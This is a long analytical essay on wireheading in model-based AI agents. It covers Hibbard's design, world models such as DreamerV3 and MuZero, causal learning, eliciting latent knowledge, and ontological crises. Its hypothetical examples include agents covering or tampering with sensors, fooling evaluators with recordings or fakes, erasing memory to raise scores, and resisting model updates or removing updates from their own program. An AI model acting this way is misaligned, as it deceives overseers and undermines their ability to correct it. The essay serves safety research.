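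The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. If two models predict different readings, enough data will outweigh a difference of that size. But the spring-back model, in which the switch changes s until the agent turns it off, predicts the same readings as the true model. In a language with a built-in instruction for springing back, it could be shorter than the true model, and no amount of data would correct that.

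### How far Hibbard's search goes

In Statement 2, Hibbard claims that the agent in the hidden-variable game is very likely to learn the true model. He bases this claim on an argument about length.

The cycle of seven readings requires at least three world variables, so a model with two sensors needs at least five rules. In the true model, four of the rules copy one variable each, and the fifth combines two. Copying alone cannot produce a cycle of seven, so no model can be shorter. Any other model of equal length would also need four copying rules and one combining rule. The combining rule would have to be one of the world rules, because otherwise the world rules would only copy and could not produce the cycle.

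Hibbard tested all 1,458 candidate models. That number comes from multiplying 3 ways to combine two variables ("and", "or", and "exactly one of the two"), 3 variables that could receive the result, 9 pairs of inputs, 9 ways to fill in the other two rules, and 2 starting values for the hidden variable. Only two candidates reproduced the cycle, and they are the same model with the inputs in a different order.

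None of the candidate models in this search include the switch in their rules, so they all describe a world that runs by itself. Hibbard adds the switch to the sensor rules afterwards, because the readings match the agent's chosen values whenever it is on. The search is therefore good evidence about how the hidden variables affect one another, but it never compares the true model with one in which the switch acts on the world. The agent has to rule out such models by letting go of the switch, or on the basis of their length.

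A preference for short models also guards against the chance coincidences that Hibbard admits could mislead the agent, because a more elaborate coincidence takes a longer model to describe. Suppose s flips against the rule 10 times in 1,000 steps, and by luck all 10 flips fall on steps when the agent bet "true", which it does half the time. The odds against this are 1,023 to 1. The coincidence would raise the odds of a model in which betting "true" causes the flips, relative to the true model, by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits. If the extra condition makes that model more than ten bits longer, the agent still picks the true model.

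The greater difficulty is finding the best model. Hibbard mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also penalizes slow programs and makes the most probable program computable in finite time, but in practice designers would still settle for a good model. The true model of the switch and its rival differ by a single clause, so a search that stops at a good model could easily stop at one with the clause in the wrong place.

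### Networks that predict the next image

Neural networks replace the search through programs with gradual adjustments to millions of numbers. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used one such design, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. Its model has a memory, which carries over from step to step, and a code, which summarizes the current image. Each step of training goes as follows:

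1. The network updates its memory from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action.
2. It predicts the next code from the memory alone.
3. The image arrives, and an encoder computes the actual code.
4. From the memory and the code, the network reconstructs the image and predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue.

Training reduces the errors in step 4 and the gap between the predicted and actual codes. A second network learns to choose actions by training on imagined sequences of 16 steps.

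DreamerV3's memory can store facts that the current image does not show, such as dirt behind a cloth. But it is trained only on errors about images, rewards and the ends of episodes. If someone covers the camera and then uncovers it, a model that remembered the dirt will predict the next code better. Unless the reward also depends on the dirt, nothing else in training favors remembering it.

DreamerV3's training can remove even that reason, because it ignores any gap between the predicted and actual codes that is smaller than 1 nat. This stops the network from making its codes easy to predict by leaving out information. Suppose the model retains no information about whether the floor is dirty and gives each possibility 50%. When it then receives an image of the floor, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it predicted everything else in the image, training would not correct it. In a busier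 scene, several small gaps would add up to more than 1 nat, and training would then penalize the model for losing track of the dirt.

Some designs do not reconstruct images. *MuDreamer* (2024) presents one such version of Dreamer and points out that reconstruction forces all the information in an observation through the model's hidden state. A network trained without reconstruction can ignore irrelevant detail, such as moving leaves, but it could also ignore a small patch of dirt.

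Joint-embedding models, which Yann LeCun advocates, use an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers. A predictor then learns to produce the numbers for the next image, or for a hidden part of the present one, without predicting pixels. The network could make this task trivial by encoding every image identically, so designers add a penalty or some other device to prevent that. Training may favour lasting facts like s, because they are easy to predict. But the encoder still computes the target numbers from the reading, so covering the lens changes them too.

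### Does good prediction require the right state?

A network that predicts well has sometimes learned the state behind its data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training data.

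Other networks predict well without learning the state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the orbits well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks learn rules of thumb that work for only one task.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests this more directly. Its model, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A person then tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall, or looking away from an object and back. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. In that earlier model, whole structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks.

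Dreamer 4's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the inventory items it generates sometimes changed over time. If a robot using this model covered its camera for ten seconds, it would have no record of the floor when it uncovered the camera. The model might still generate a convincing floor, but it wouldn't necessarily match the real one.

An agent that practised only inside Dreamer 4 was the first to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, although it did so in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes. Hafner and colleagues took two precautions that matter for wishful models. They let the model's predictions depend on the agent's actions but not on its current task. They also taught the agent with extra recordings of successful play, but did not train the model's predictions on these, to avoid "optimistic generations".

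The agent's reward came from a network that learned to predict events logged in the recordings, such as obtaining an item. The network was therefore trained on more than the image, since the game tracks whether the player has a diamond, whatever the screen shows. A cleaning robot has no such log, so its designers would have to create one, for example by inspecting the floor themselves.

### Networks that predict only reward and value

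Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero, a program whose model does not predict images. MuZero turns its past observations into a hidden state. For each action it considers, it computes a new hidden state and an immediate reward, and from each hidden state it predicts which action to take and how much reward will follow. It learns by running its model five steps ahead and comparing its predictions with the rewards that followed, the values it later estimated and the actions that a longer search preferred.

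MuZero matched an earlier program, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero had been given the rules. MuZero's training does not require a hidden state to correspond to the real state of the game, or to contain enough information to reproduce the screen.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain what such a model has to get right. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a value. The updated value of a state s is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

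T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its camera detects no dirt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The floor is dirty, and the robot is considering whether to cover the lens. The true model predicts a covered lens and a dirty floor, while a false model predicts an uncovered lens and a clean floor. If the robot never uncovers the lens, both outcomes are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the models are value equivalent. But if it uncovers the lens on its next action and then leaves the floor as it is, the true outcome is worth 1 and the false one is worth 10.

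A value-equivalent model therefore has to retain information about the dirt only if its training includes policies that let the dirt affect the reward again. If the reward came from people inspecting the floor, the two outcomes would immediately produce different rewards, and the model would have to distinguish them.

Fewer models remain equivalent as Grimm and colleagues add policies and functions. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, specifying where every action leads takes 360 independent numbers. Two policies and three functions may leave 340 of these undetermined. All 360 are certain to be fixed only with four suitably different policies and ten independent functions, which leave the true model as the only one possible.

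Value-equivalent models are meant to be incomplete, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models of limited size can do better when they leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task. This is sensible when the reward measures what people want. But if the reward comes from a sensor that the agent can cover, the model may leave out the information needed to tell the state of the world apart from the sensor reading.

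*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates policies poorly when they differ from those in its training. MuZero's search partly compensates by favouring actions that its policy already recommends, for which the model is more accurate. A habit of leaving the lens alone would protect a robot in the same way, but only while the habit lasted.

Hibbard's design also has no external reward for a value-equivalent model to predict. His agent computes its utility from the model, so training the model to predict that utility would be circular. For example, a model in which every floor is clean would perfectly predict the utility computed from it. The designers would have to provide a separate reward during training, and the model would then keep whatever distinctions that reward depends on.

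### Seeing a value and setting it

Causal learning distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. Suppose the switch in the coin game is off. If the agent sees "true" on its sensor, s is certainly true. If something forces the sensor to show "true" instead, s is as likely to be false as it was before:

P(s = true | o = true) = 1

P(s = true | do(o = true)) = 0.5

The "do" means that something outside the usual rules sets the variable. A causal Bayesian network represents the rules as arrows from causes to effects. To predict the result of setting a variable, you delete the arrows that lead into it and keep the rest. The true model has an arrow from s to o, so setting o does not change s, as it would if the arrow ran from o to s.

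Hibbard's remedy needs this distinction. The agent knows when it has turned on the switch, but not which variable the switch sets. That variable is o in the true model and s in the rival. The agent would already have to know which one is right to use a causal learning method that requires as input the variable each experiment changes.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must already have learned a causal model, but they don't propose a way to learn one.

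They consider an agent that sees some variables, makes one decision and gets a score. Someone may first alter the environment with a "local intervention", which sets a variable or transforms its value without regard to the other variables. Someone may also choose between several interventions at random. The agent knows which alteration has taken place but cannot practise under the new conditions. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

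1. The agent's decision affects its score but not the environment.
2. The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's best policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the full causal network of everything that influences the score. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers. If the agent's policies are slightly worse than the best, the network they determine is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links.

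The proof recovers the network from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a floor is dirty without seeing it, and gets a point if it is right. Someone makes the floor dirty with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent should switch its guess to "dirty" when the total probability of dirt passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, the floor must be dirty 20% of the time when nobody interferes, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Similar comparisons show how variables affect one another, including variables the agent never sees.

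In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, an agent has to guess a label from features that the label causes, much as dirt on a floor affects a robot's camera image. To guess well after any known change to the label or the features, the agent must have learned which causes the other. A robot that always made the best guess about the floor, even after someone had covered its lens, would therefore have to know that the dirt affects the image and not the reverse.

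That is close to what Hibbard needs, but it depends on how the designers score the robot. If the robot gets a point for guessing what its camera currently shows, it can copy the reading under every change. One policy is then always best, which violates the second assumption, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also gives no method for learning the network. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine.

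Under the first assumption, the agent's decisions cannot change the lens, so the agent cannot tamper with it. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to agents that act on their environment, because they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

### What general agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow the agent to act on the world. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each of which may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "open the door, then press the button". For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that such an agent's choices determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

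√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For instance, the agent can aim for a lever to work in more than half of its attempts or to fail in at least half, and its first move shows which it is pursuing. Varying the fraction reveals how reliable the lever is.

Suppose the lever works half the time. For a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible chance of success reaches the same accuracy with goals of 101 steps. But for a rare event with probability 0.0001, the perfect agent's estimate could be off by 0.002, which is 20 times the true probability.

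Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its first action doesn't need to learn a model.

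The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it does not show that a capable agent can tell its sensor from the world. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it saw only part of the state. If a robot treated its camera images as the state, the theorem would show at best that the robot can predict images.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent damage such as paint on a lens. In addition, an agent can do well at every goal without knowing how variables at the same moment affect one another. If a sensor always shows s in the same step, the probabilities of the next state usually fit an arrow from s to the sensor as well as one from the sensor to s. The direction of the arrow would matter if someone else covered the lens, a kind of change that the 2024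 theorem requires an agent to handle.

### When every model is false

All of these methods may fail if no model that the agent can consider is true, a situation known as misspecification. Robert Berk showed in 1966 what Bayesian learning then does. Under fairly mild conditions, the agent becomes certain of whichever model comes closest to the truth, in the sense of minimizing

D(P* ‖ q) = E[log P*(o) − log q(o)]

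where P* gives the true probabilities of the readings, q gives the model's, and the average is over readings from the real world. The model that predicts the readings best may still be wrong about the world.

To see how this could lead to tampering, suppose the sensor in the coin game is sticky. After the agent lets go of the switch, the sensor keeps showing the chosen value 60% of the time, although s never changed. The agent considers only two models, neither of which allows for a sticky sensor. In one, the switch changes the sensor, and in the other, it changes the world. In both, the sensor reading is wrong 1% of the time.

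The odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the sensor model each time the old value comes back, and by the same factor towards the rival each time the sensor sticks. In ten tests the sensor will typically stick six times, leaving the odds at 99², or about 9,800 to 1, in favour of the rival. More tests make the agent more certain that the switch changes the world. A third model, in which the sensor can stick, would correct the mistake, but only if someone had included it or the agent could find it.

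The closest model also depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent keeps its lens covered, every model that predicts a black image is equally close.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents in this position. An ordinary Bayesian model gives a probability for every possible reading. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such models, and it can be true even if it leaves much of the world undescribed. For example, it might specify that the switch never changes s and leave open what the sensor shows afterwards, so a sticky sensor would not refute it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

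Choosing by the worst case can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through, because the worst case may change as the agent learns more. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by having the agent keep track of the utility it expected in situations that did not occur. For hypotheses the agent can learn, the aim is to guarantee that it eventually does about as well as the hypothesis implies it can, even if the rest of the world is too complicated for it to model.

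Suppose the agent in the coin game cannot tell whether the switch changes the sensor or the world, and it does not assign probabilities to the two models. Never touching the switch earns 0.875 per step under both models, which is better than the worst case for either way of using it. Under the simplest form of the rule, the agent therefore leaves the switch alone, even in a case where a Bayesian agent would have been 99% sure that tampering worked.

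This protection depends on which models the set contains. Suppose the set also includes a model in which an agent that leaves the switch off loses every bet. Honest play is then worth 0 in the worst case, and if keeping the switch on still guarantees 0.5, the agent will tamper. The agent can't rule out that model from experience either, because it never learns which bets it has lost. Infra-Bayesianism in its basic form also defines utility on histories of actions and observations, as AIXI does. A designer who wants the agent to value s therefore still has to connect the utility function to a variable that the agent may not have learned.

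## How does the utility function find its objects in the model, and what if the model changes?

A designer who defines utility as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" depends on the agent to find John Smith in its model. The model may contain thousands of unnamed variables, and an algorithm has to match the description to the right ones, which Hibbard calls binding. An agent can predict its readings perfectly and still bind its utility function to the wrong variable.

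### From a description to a variable

Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designers know about the environment in advance. If they know it completely, as they know the rules of chess, they can program the model and write the utility function in its terms. If they know nothing about it, they cannot define a utility function on the model. Hibbard doubts that other kinds of agent would do better then. A reward that accurately guides an agent already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment, and a designer who scores observations has to know which ones are good.

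The physical world falls between these extremes. Designers know that it contains people, businesses and pollutants, and they can describe these things before the agent has learned how to represent them. For a person, they might give a name and address, a physical description and some photographs. Hibbard assumes that the utility function comes with an algorithm for matching such descriptions to objects in the model. He points to research on recognizing people and objects, but does not say how the matching works.

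Hibbard's two betting games show how much a description can depend on assumptions about the environment. In the hidden-variable game, the agent has to bet on the variable that its sensors do not show. The sensors show two of the world's three variables, so only r fits. The coin game also has three variables but only one sensor, so the same description would fit both r and v. The agent would have no way to choose between them, however well it predicted its sensor readings. Hibbard accepts that a description may match several variables or none, and he treats the description as an assumption that the designers make about the environment.

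### Why good predictions are not enough

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch calls how to recognize and describe the patterns we value a "really hard question". She considers this strictly harder than specifying rewards, because a utility function can always represent a reward system and the designer has to know the utility function ahead of time. A commenter on her post adds that the agent has to distinguish real utility from apparent utility using only sensory data.

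The agent's learning method does not ensure that the utility function can find its objects in the model, because it selects models by how well they predict readings. If the true environment is among the candidate models, the agent may eventually find it, and the designers could in principle have decided beforehand what to value in it. But the real world contains computers, including the agent's own, so it is at least as complicated as any program the agent can run. The agent's best model will therefore be an approximation, and it may leave out distinctions that the utility function needs.

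Suppose a cleaning robot has enough memory to model either the wallpaper pattern or the dirt under the sofa, but not both. Its camera records the wallpaper all day and the space under the sofa once a week. The robot keeps the model with the wallpaper because it predicts far more of what the camera records. If the robot's utility function refers to the dirt under the sofa, the model then contains no object that matches it.

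### The diamond in the vault

Designers could try to teach the binding by example. They would show the agent many situations, say whether each one is good, and let it find the variable that fits their answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem that such training would have to solve, which is how to get a model to report what it represents about events off camera. In the report's example, an AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. One part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and another part looks for a sequence with good results. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened to the diamond. The prediction model may represent the tampering, because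 doing so helps it predict the picture, but a person looking at the picture cannot see it.

A utility function over the model's states needs the same information. Suppose the designers train a small program, a readout, to take the model's internal state and return whether the diamond is there. They use 10,000 cases (an invented figure) in which people watched the video and wrote down what they thought. At least two readouts could come out of this training:

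- The diamond readout returns the value of the model's variable for the diamond.
- The camera readout returns what a person watching the video would say.

If nobody tampered with a camera in any of the 10,000 cases, both readouts match every answer. They differ once the planner considers tampering:

| Plan | Utility with the diamond readout | Utility with the camera readout |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond, with a 95% chance of success | 0.95 | 0.95 |
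| Let a thief take it and play an old recording | 0 | 1 |

When the utility function uses the camera readout, the AI plays the recording. Its model correctly predicts that the diamond will be gone, so a better model would not change its choice. The AI wireheads even though its utility function is defined on the model's states, as Hibbard proposed.

Mistakes in the examples make this worse. If a thief fooled the camera in 100 of the 10,000 cases and people answered that the diamond was still there, the diamond readout would match 9,900 of the answers and the camera readout would match all of them. Training would favour the camera readout.

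Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of both points. They consider an agent that answers questions and an evaluator who rewards any answer that agrees with the evaluator's own best guess. An honest agent gives the answer that it thinks most probable. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator thinks most probable. The theorems are about robustly capable agents, which choose the best policy under every relevant change to their environment:

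1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

They give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion rather than whether the code is correct. The difference appears only when the AI sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

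The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may go wrong, but not how often. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent or favour some kinds of agent. Favouring short descriptions would not necessarily help, because a cleaning robot's model already has a variable for the sensor reading, and a description that picks out that variable could be very short.

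Better answers help. If people had walked into the vault in the 100 tampered cases and correctly written that the diamond was gone, the camera readout would have been wrong 100 times. But a readout for "what a person who inspects the vault would say" would still match every answer, and the AI could satisfy it by leaving a glass copy on the stand. Each improvement in the inspections makes deception harder, and the designers have to keep improving them until the AI can't carry out any of the deceptions that remain.

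Designers could also keep one sensor's data out of training and use it as a check. *some hacky elk ideas* suggests that this would work best if fooling that sensor took separate work from fooling the others. It also notes that the readings after successful tampering can be identical to readings without tampering. In that case, the model can predict the tampering only from earlier signs, which people do not know how to recognize.

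### Objects that may not exist

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its designers use the same set of variables, so a question about the diamond always refers to something in the agent's model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers what happens when this assumption fails. People care about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They want other people to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them. But "happy" is a variable in a person's model of the world, and may correspond to nothing outside that model. For example, Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

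An agent with Hibbard's design would either fail or look for ghosts forever. Ghosts are an easy case because the binding clearly ought to fail. A detailed model of John Smith's body, by contrast, might contain a hundred variables related to "healthy", and an agent could satisfy some of them in ways that nobody would call health.

The AI cannot simply adopt the person's model. That model defines the things the person values, but its predictions may be poor. The AI's own model may predict much better but not contain those things. Wentworth also points out that people usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts sense data. It is unclear what it would mean to accurately estimate a variable that corresponds to nothing in the world.

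He is more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Trees occur in many places, and looking at one helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern. This supports Hibbard's expectation that descriptions will work for agents in the physical world. Wireheading is still a danger, though, because a camera image is also a pattern that helps with prediction. The agent may have good variables for both the dirt and the image and still not know which one its designers meant.

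Asking people more questions may not settle this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but does not notice killings that none of the pictures show. The AI might conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but then the person would have to predict their effects. Some actions might not fit into the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

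### When the agent gets a new model

Even a correct binding may not last. An agent that keeps learning will sometimes replace its model with a better one, and the new model may not contain the variable that its utility function referred to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all.

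An agent that values only its sensor readings avoids an ontological crisis when its model changes, because the possible readings stay the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate. Valuing only sensor readings therefore exposes the agent to wireheading.

His own proposal is to translate the utility function. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ each have a finite number of hidden states. He looks for a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utility function U over that distribution.

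To find φ, de Blanc also uses a function φ⁻¹ that translates in the other direction. The two functions should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent could translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. Let T be a model's transition probabilities for action x and A its probabilities for each sensor reading. Let D measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimize

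Σ_x [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula in the paper translates the sensor terms once too often, but de Blanc's description in words gives this version.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step. This translation was the best of ten runs. The last column is not in his paper but follows from his numbers.

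| New cell | Old cell that φ assigns to it | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With its original goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been old cell 3, it would go to new cell 4, one step from the right end. That is reasonable if the designers cared about the distance from the right end but wrong if they cared about the distance from the left, and the agent cannot determine which from the two models.

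De Blanc says that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original. This holds for the end cells, but new cell 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time. He calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

De Blanc's method has a further weakness that matters for wireheading. Suppose a robot's old model had only two states, "clean" and "dirty", and treated every picture without dirt as a clean floor. Its better new model adds a third state, "dirty floor behind a covered lens", in which the camera also detects no dirt. De Blanc's method would map this state to "clean", because no other old state produces a picture without dirt. The translated utility function would then value the covered lens as highly as a clean floor, even though the new model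 represents the covered lens correctly.

Hibbard would have the agent return to the original description and match it to the new model. If the description could distinguish a floor from a picture of a floor, this would correct the old mistake. But the description might match nothing in the new model, or something quite different from before. Hibbard expects bindings to change in this way, and believes they do in people, who keep learning about the things that motivate them.

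De Blanc also suggests that programmers could translate the utility function into each of a family of possible models before turning the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function ready for any model in the family that it later adopted. It would still inherit any errors in the original model and the translation.

### One belief, two codes

Changing the model can cause trouble even if the old and new models represent the same beliefs. In the belief-based design in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the reward function takes the agent's belief state, a list of numbers, as input. One model might represent a 90% chance of state 1 and a 10% chance of state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9).

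Suppose state 1 is a clean floor and the reward is the first number in the list. With the first code, a robot that is 90% sure the floor is clean gets a reward of 0.9. If its designers install a model with the second code, the robot gets 0.1 for the same belief. It can now get 0.9 by becoming 90% sure that the floor is dirty, so it has a reason to spread dirt.

How the robot reacts to a planned update depends on whether it takes the change into account. An agent that does, as in Claim 8 of the paper, predicts that it will use the new model to choose its later actions, but it scores the results with its present one. In this case, the robot foresees that it will spread dirt after the update, gives this a low score and has a reason to prevent the update. This could happen even if the new model were much more accurate.

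The agent might also be satisfied if the designers changed the reward function to match the new code. The claim is only that an agent "may" want to preserve its model, because the paper's causal diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

As mentioned earlier, an agent has no incentive to influence its future models if it plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions (Claim 9). The designers also have to make sure that the agent doesn't treat its future models as evidence about the world, because if it did, it might want to influence them. Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions.

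A robot of this kind would not resist an update, but it would have no incentive to stop someone from installing a worse model, and it would not foresee that the new code will make it spread dirt. The designers would have to check after every update that the reward function still reads the belief state correctly.

They would have to do this even if the code stayed the same. A neural network's belief state may consist of hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, and a reward function trained to read them on ordinary examples may misread unusual ones. The paper offers some reassurance. If an agent leaves its model alone, the relationship between states of the world and belief states remains stable, so the belief states are readable in principle, although someone still has to learn to read them.

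Hibbard notes that an agent also cannot rely on planning to improve its model, because it would have to judge the new model's predictions with the old one. Suppose an agent thinks that a coin is fair and considers a model in which heads comes up 80% of the time. If the coin were fair, the new model would need an average of 0.32 more bits per toss to encode the results, so the change looks like a mistake. But if four in five past tosses were heads, the new model would have needed an average of 0.28 fewer bits per toss. The agent has to look back at its history to discover this, so Hibbard makes learning a fixed part of the agent's definition rather than something it chooses to do.

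### Present or future beliefs?

An agent that considers a possible future can score it in two ways. It can ask what its present model predicts about the floor, or it can ask what it will believe about the floor when that future arrives. For an action a after history h, the scores are

present model: V(a) = P(clean | ha)

future belief: V(a) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · b(o)

where b(o) is the probability of a clean floor that the agent will hold after it observes o.

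If the agent updates its beliefs correctly and remembers everything it has done, b(o) equals P(clean | hao) and the two scores are the same, as they were for the forged health report.

The rules differ if the robot can erase that memory. Suppose it is looking at a dirty floor and has a 90% chance of cleaning it successfully (an invented figure):

| What the robot does | Score by its present model | Score by its future belief |
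|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Puts up a photograph of a clean floor and remembers it | 0 | 0 |
| Puts up the photograph, erases the record and trusts its camera | 0 | 1 |

A robot that scores plans by its future beliefs will put up the photograph and erase the record, even if its model is perfect.

A robot that understands its own habits can still raise its score with the photograph. Suppose half of all floors have stains that it cannot remove, and it knows that whenever it finds a stain, it puts up a photograph and erases the record. When it later sees a clean floor, it will give the floor only a 50% chance of being clean. Its score still rises from 0 to 0.5, because it had just seen a stain when it chose to put up the photograph. On floors that really are clean, its confidence falls from 1 to 0.5, so its average belief over all floors does not change. The robot can gain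 because it decides after it has seen the stain and can then discard what it saw.

In his 2015 book, Hibbard introduced a notation that makes the choice between the rules explicit, the two-argument utility function:

u(h_m, h) = proc(λ(h_m))(h)

The agent learns its model λ(h_m) from the history h_m. A procedure, proc, finds the right objects in that model and produces a utility function that scores the history h. In the book's planning equations, h_m stays fixed while the agent compares possible futures h, so the agent scores them all with the same model. If the agent instead set h_m equal to each h, it would score each future with the model it would have learned by then.

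This second choice is dangerous for an agent that uses only its most probable model, even if its memory is perfect. In the coin game, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the true model and 0.4 to the rival, in which the switch changes the world. It could use the switch for one step just as the coin sets s, and then let go. The new value of s would match the agent's chosen value with probability 0.5 under the true model and 1 under the rival. A match would raise the rival's probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, and the agent would adopt the rival.

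The agent currently trusts the true model, so it expects a match half the time. If it scores each future with the model it will have by then, it expects to calculate a utility of 1 per step after a match, because it will believe that it controls s, and 0.875 otherwise. The average is about 0.94, compared with 0.875 if it never uses the switch, so it has a reason to run the test because the test might mislead it. The agent updates its probabilities correctly, since the rival's expected probability after the test is still 0.4, but if it keeps only the more probable model, it treats a probability of 0.57 as certainty.

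If the agent scores the same futures with its present model, it expects to earn only 0.5 per step after a match, because it would then keep the switch on without any benefit. The average falls to about 0.69, so the agent has a reason to avoid the test. Avoiding it protects the agent from a false belief, but if the rival model is true, the agent won't discover that.

Hibbard faces the same choice when he lets an agent take its utilities from people's values. If the agent judges futures by how satisfied people will be in them, altering people's brains may be the easiest way to satisfy them. He therefore has the agent's model predict how people as they are now would rate each future, and adds a third argument to the utility function to record whose values count. Similarly, Heinisch finds that an agent whose utility function may change will wirehead whenever it can if it scores everything by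 its final utility function.

The drawback of keeping h_m fixed is that the utility function stays bound to a model the agent learned from a limited history. Hibbard wants the agent to update both the model and the utility function as it gathers more experience. But he recognizes that an agent that maximizes its current utility function may calculate that a future update would lower its score and try to remove the updates from its own program.

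## Can an agent model itself accurately enough?

To remove updates from its own program, an agent has to know that it has a program and that its actions can change that program. Hibbard's betting agents model the sensors and the switch, but not the memory that holds their history or the program that calculates their utility. In a physical agent, that memory and program are part of the world that its actions can affect. A cleaning robot, for example, can spill water on its own circuit board.

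A complete model of a world that includes the agent would also include the model itself. If a robot with a million bits of memory kept an exact copy of that memory in its model, the copy would fill all million bits and leave no room to represent anything else, such as the floor. The robot could use a shorter description instead. A program can also reconstruct its own source code without storing a second copy, using a technique called quining.

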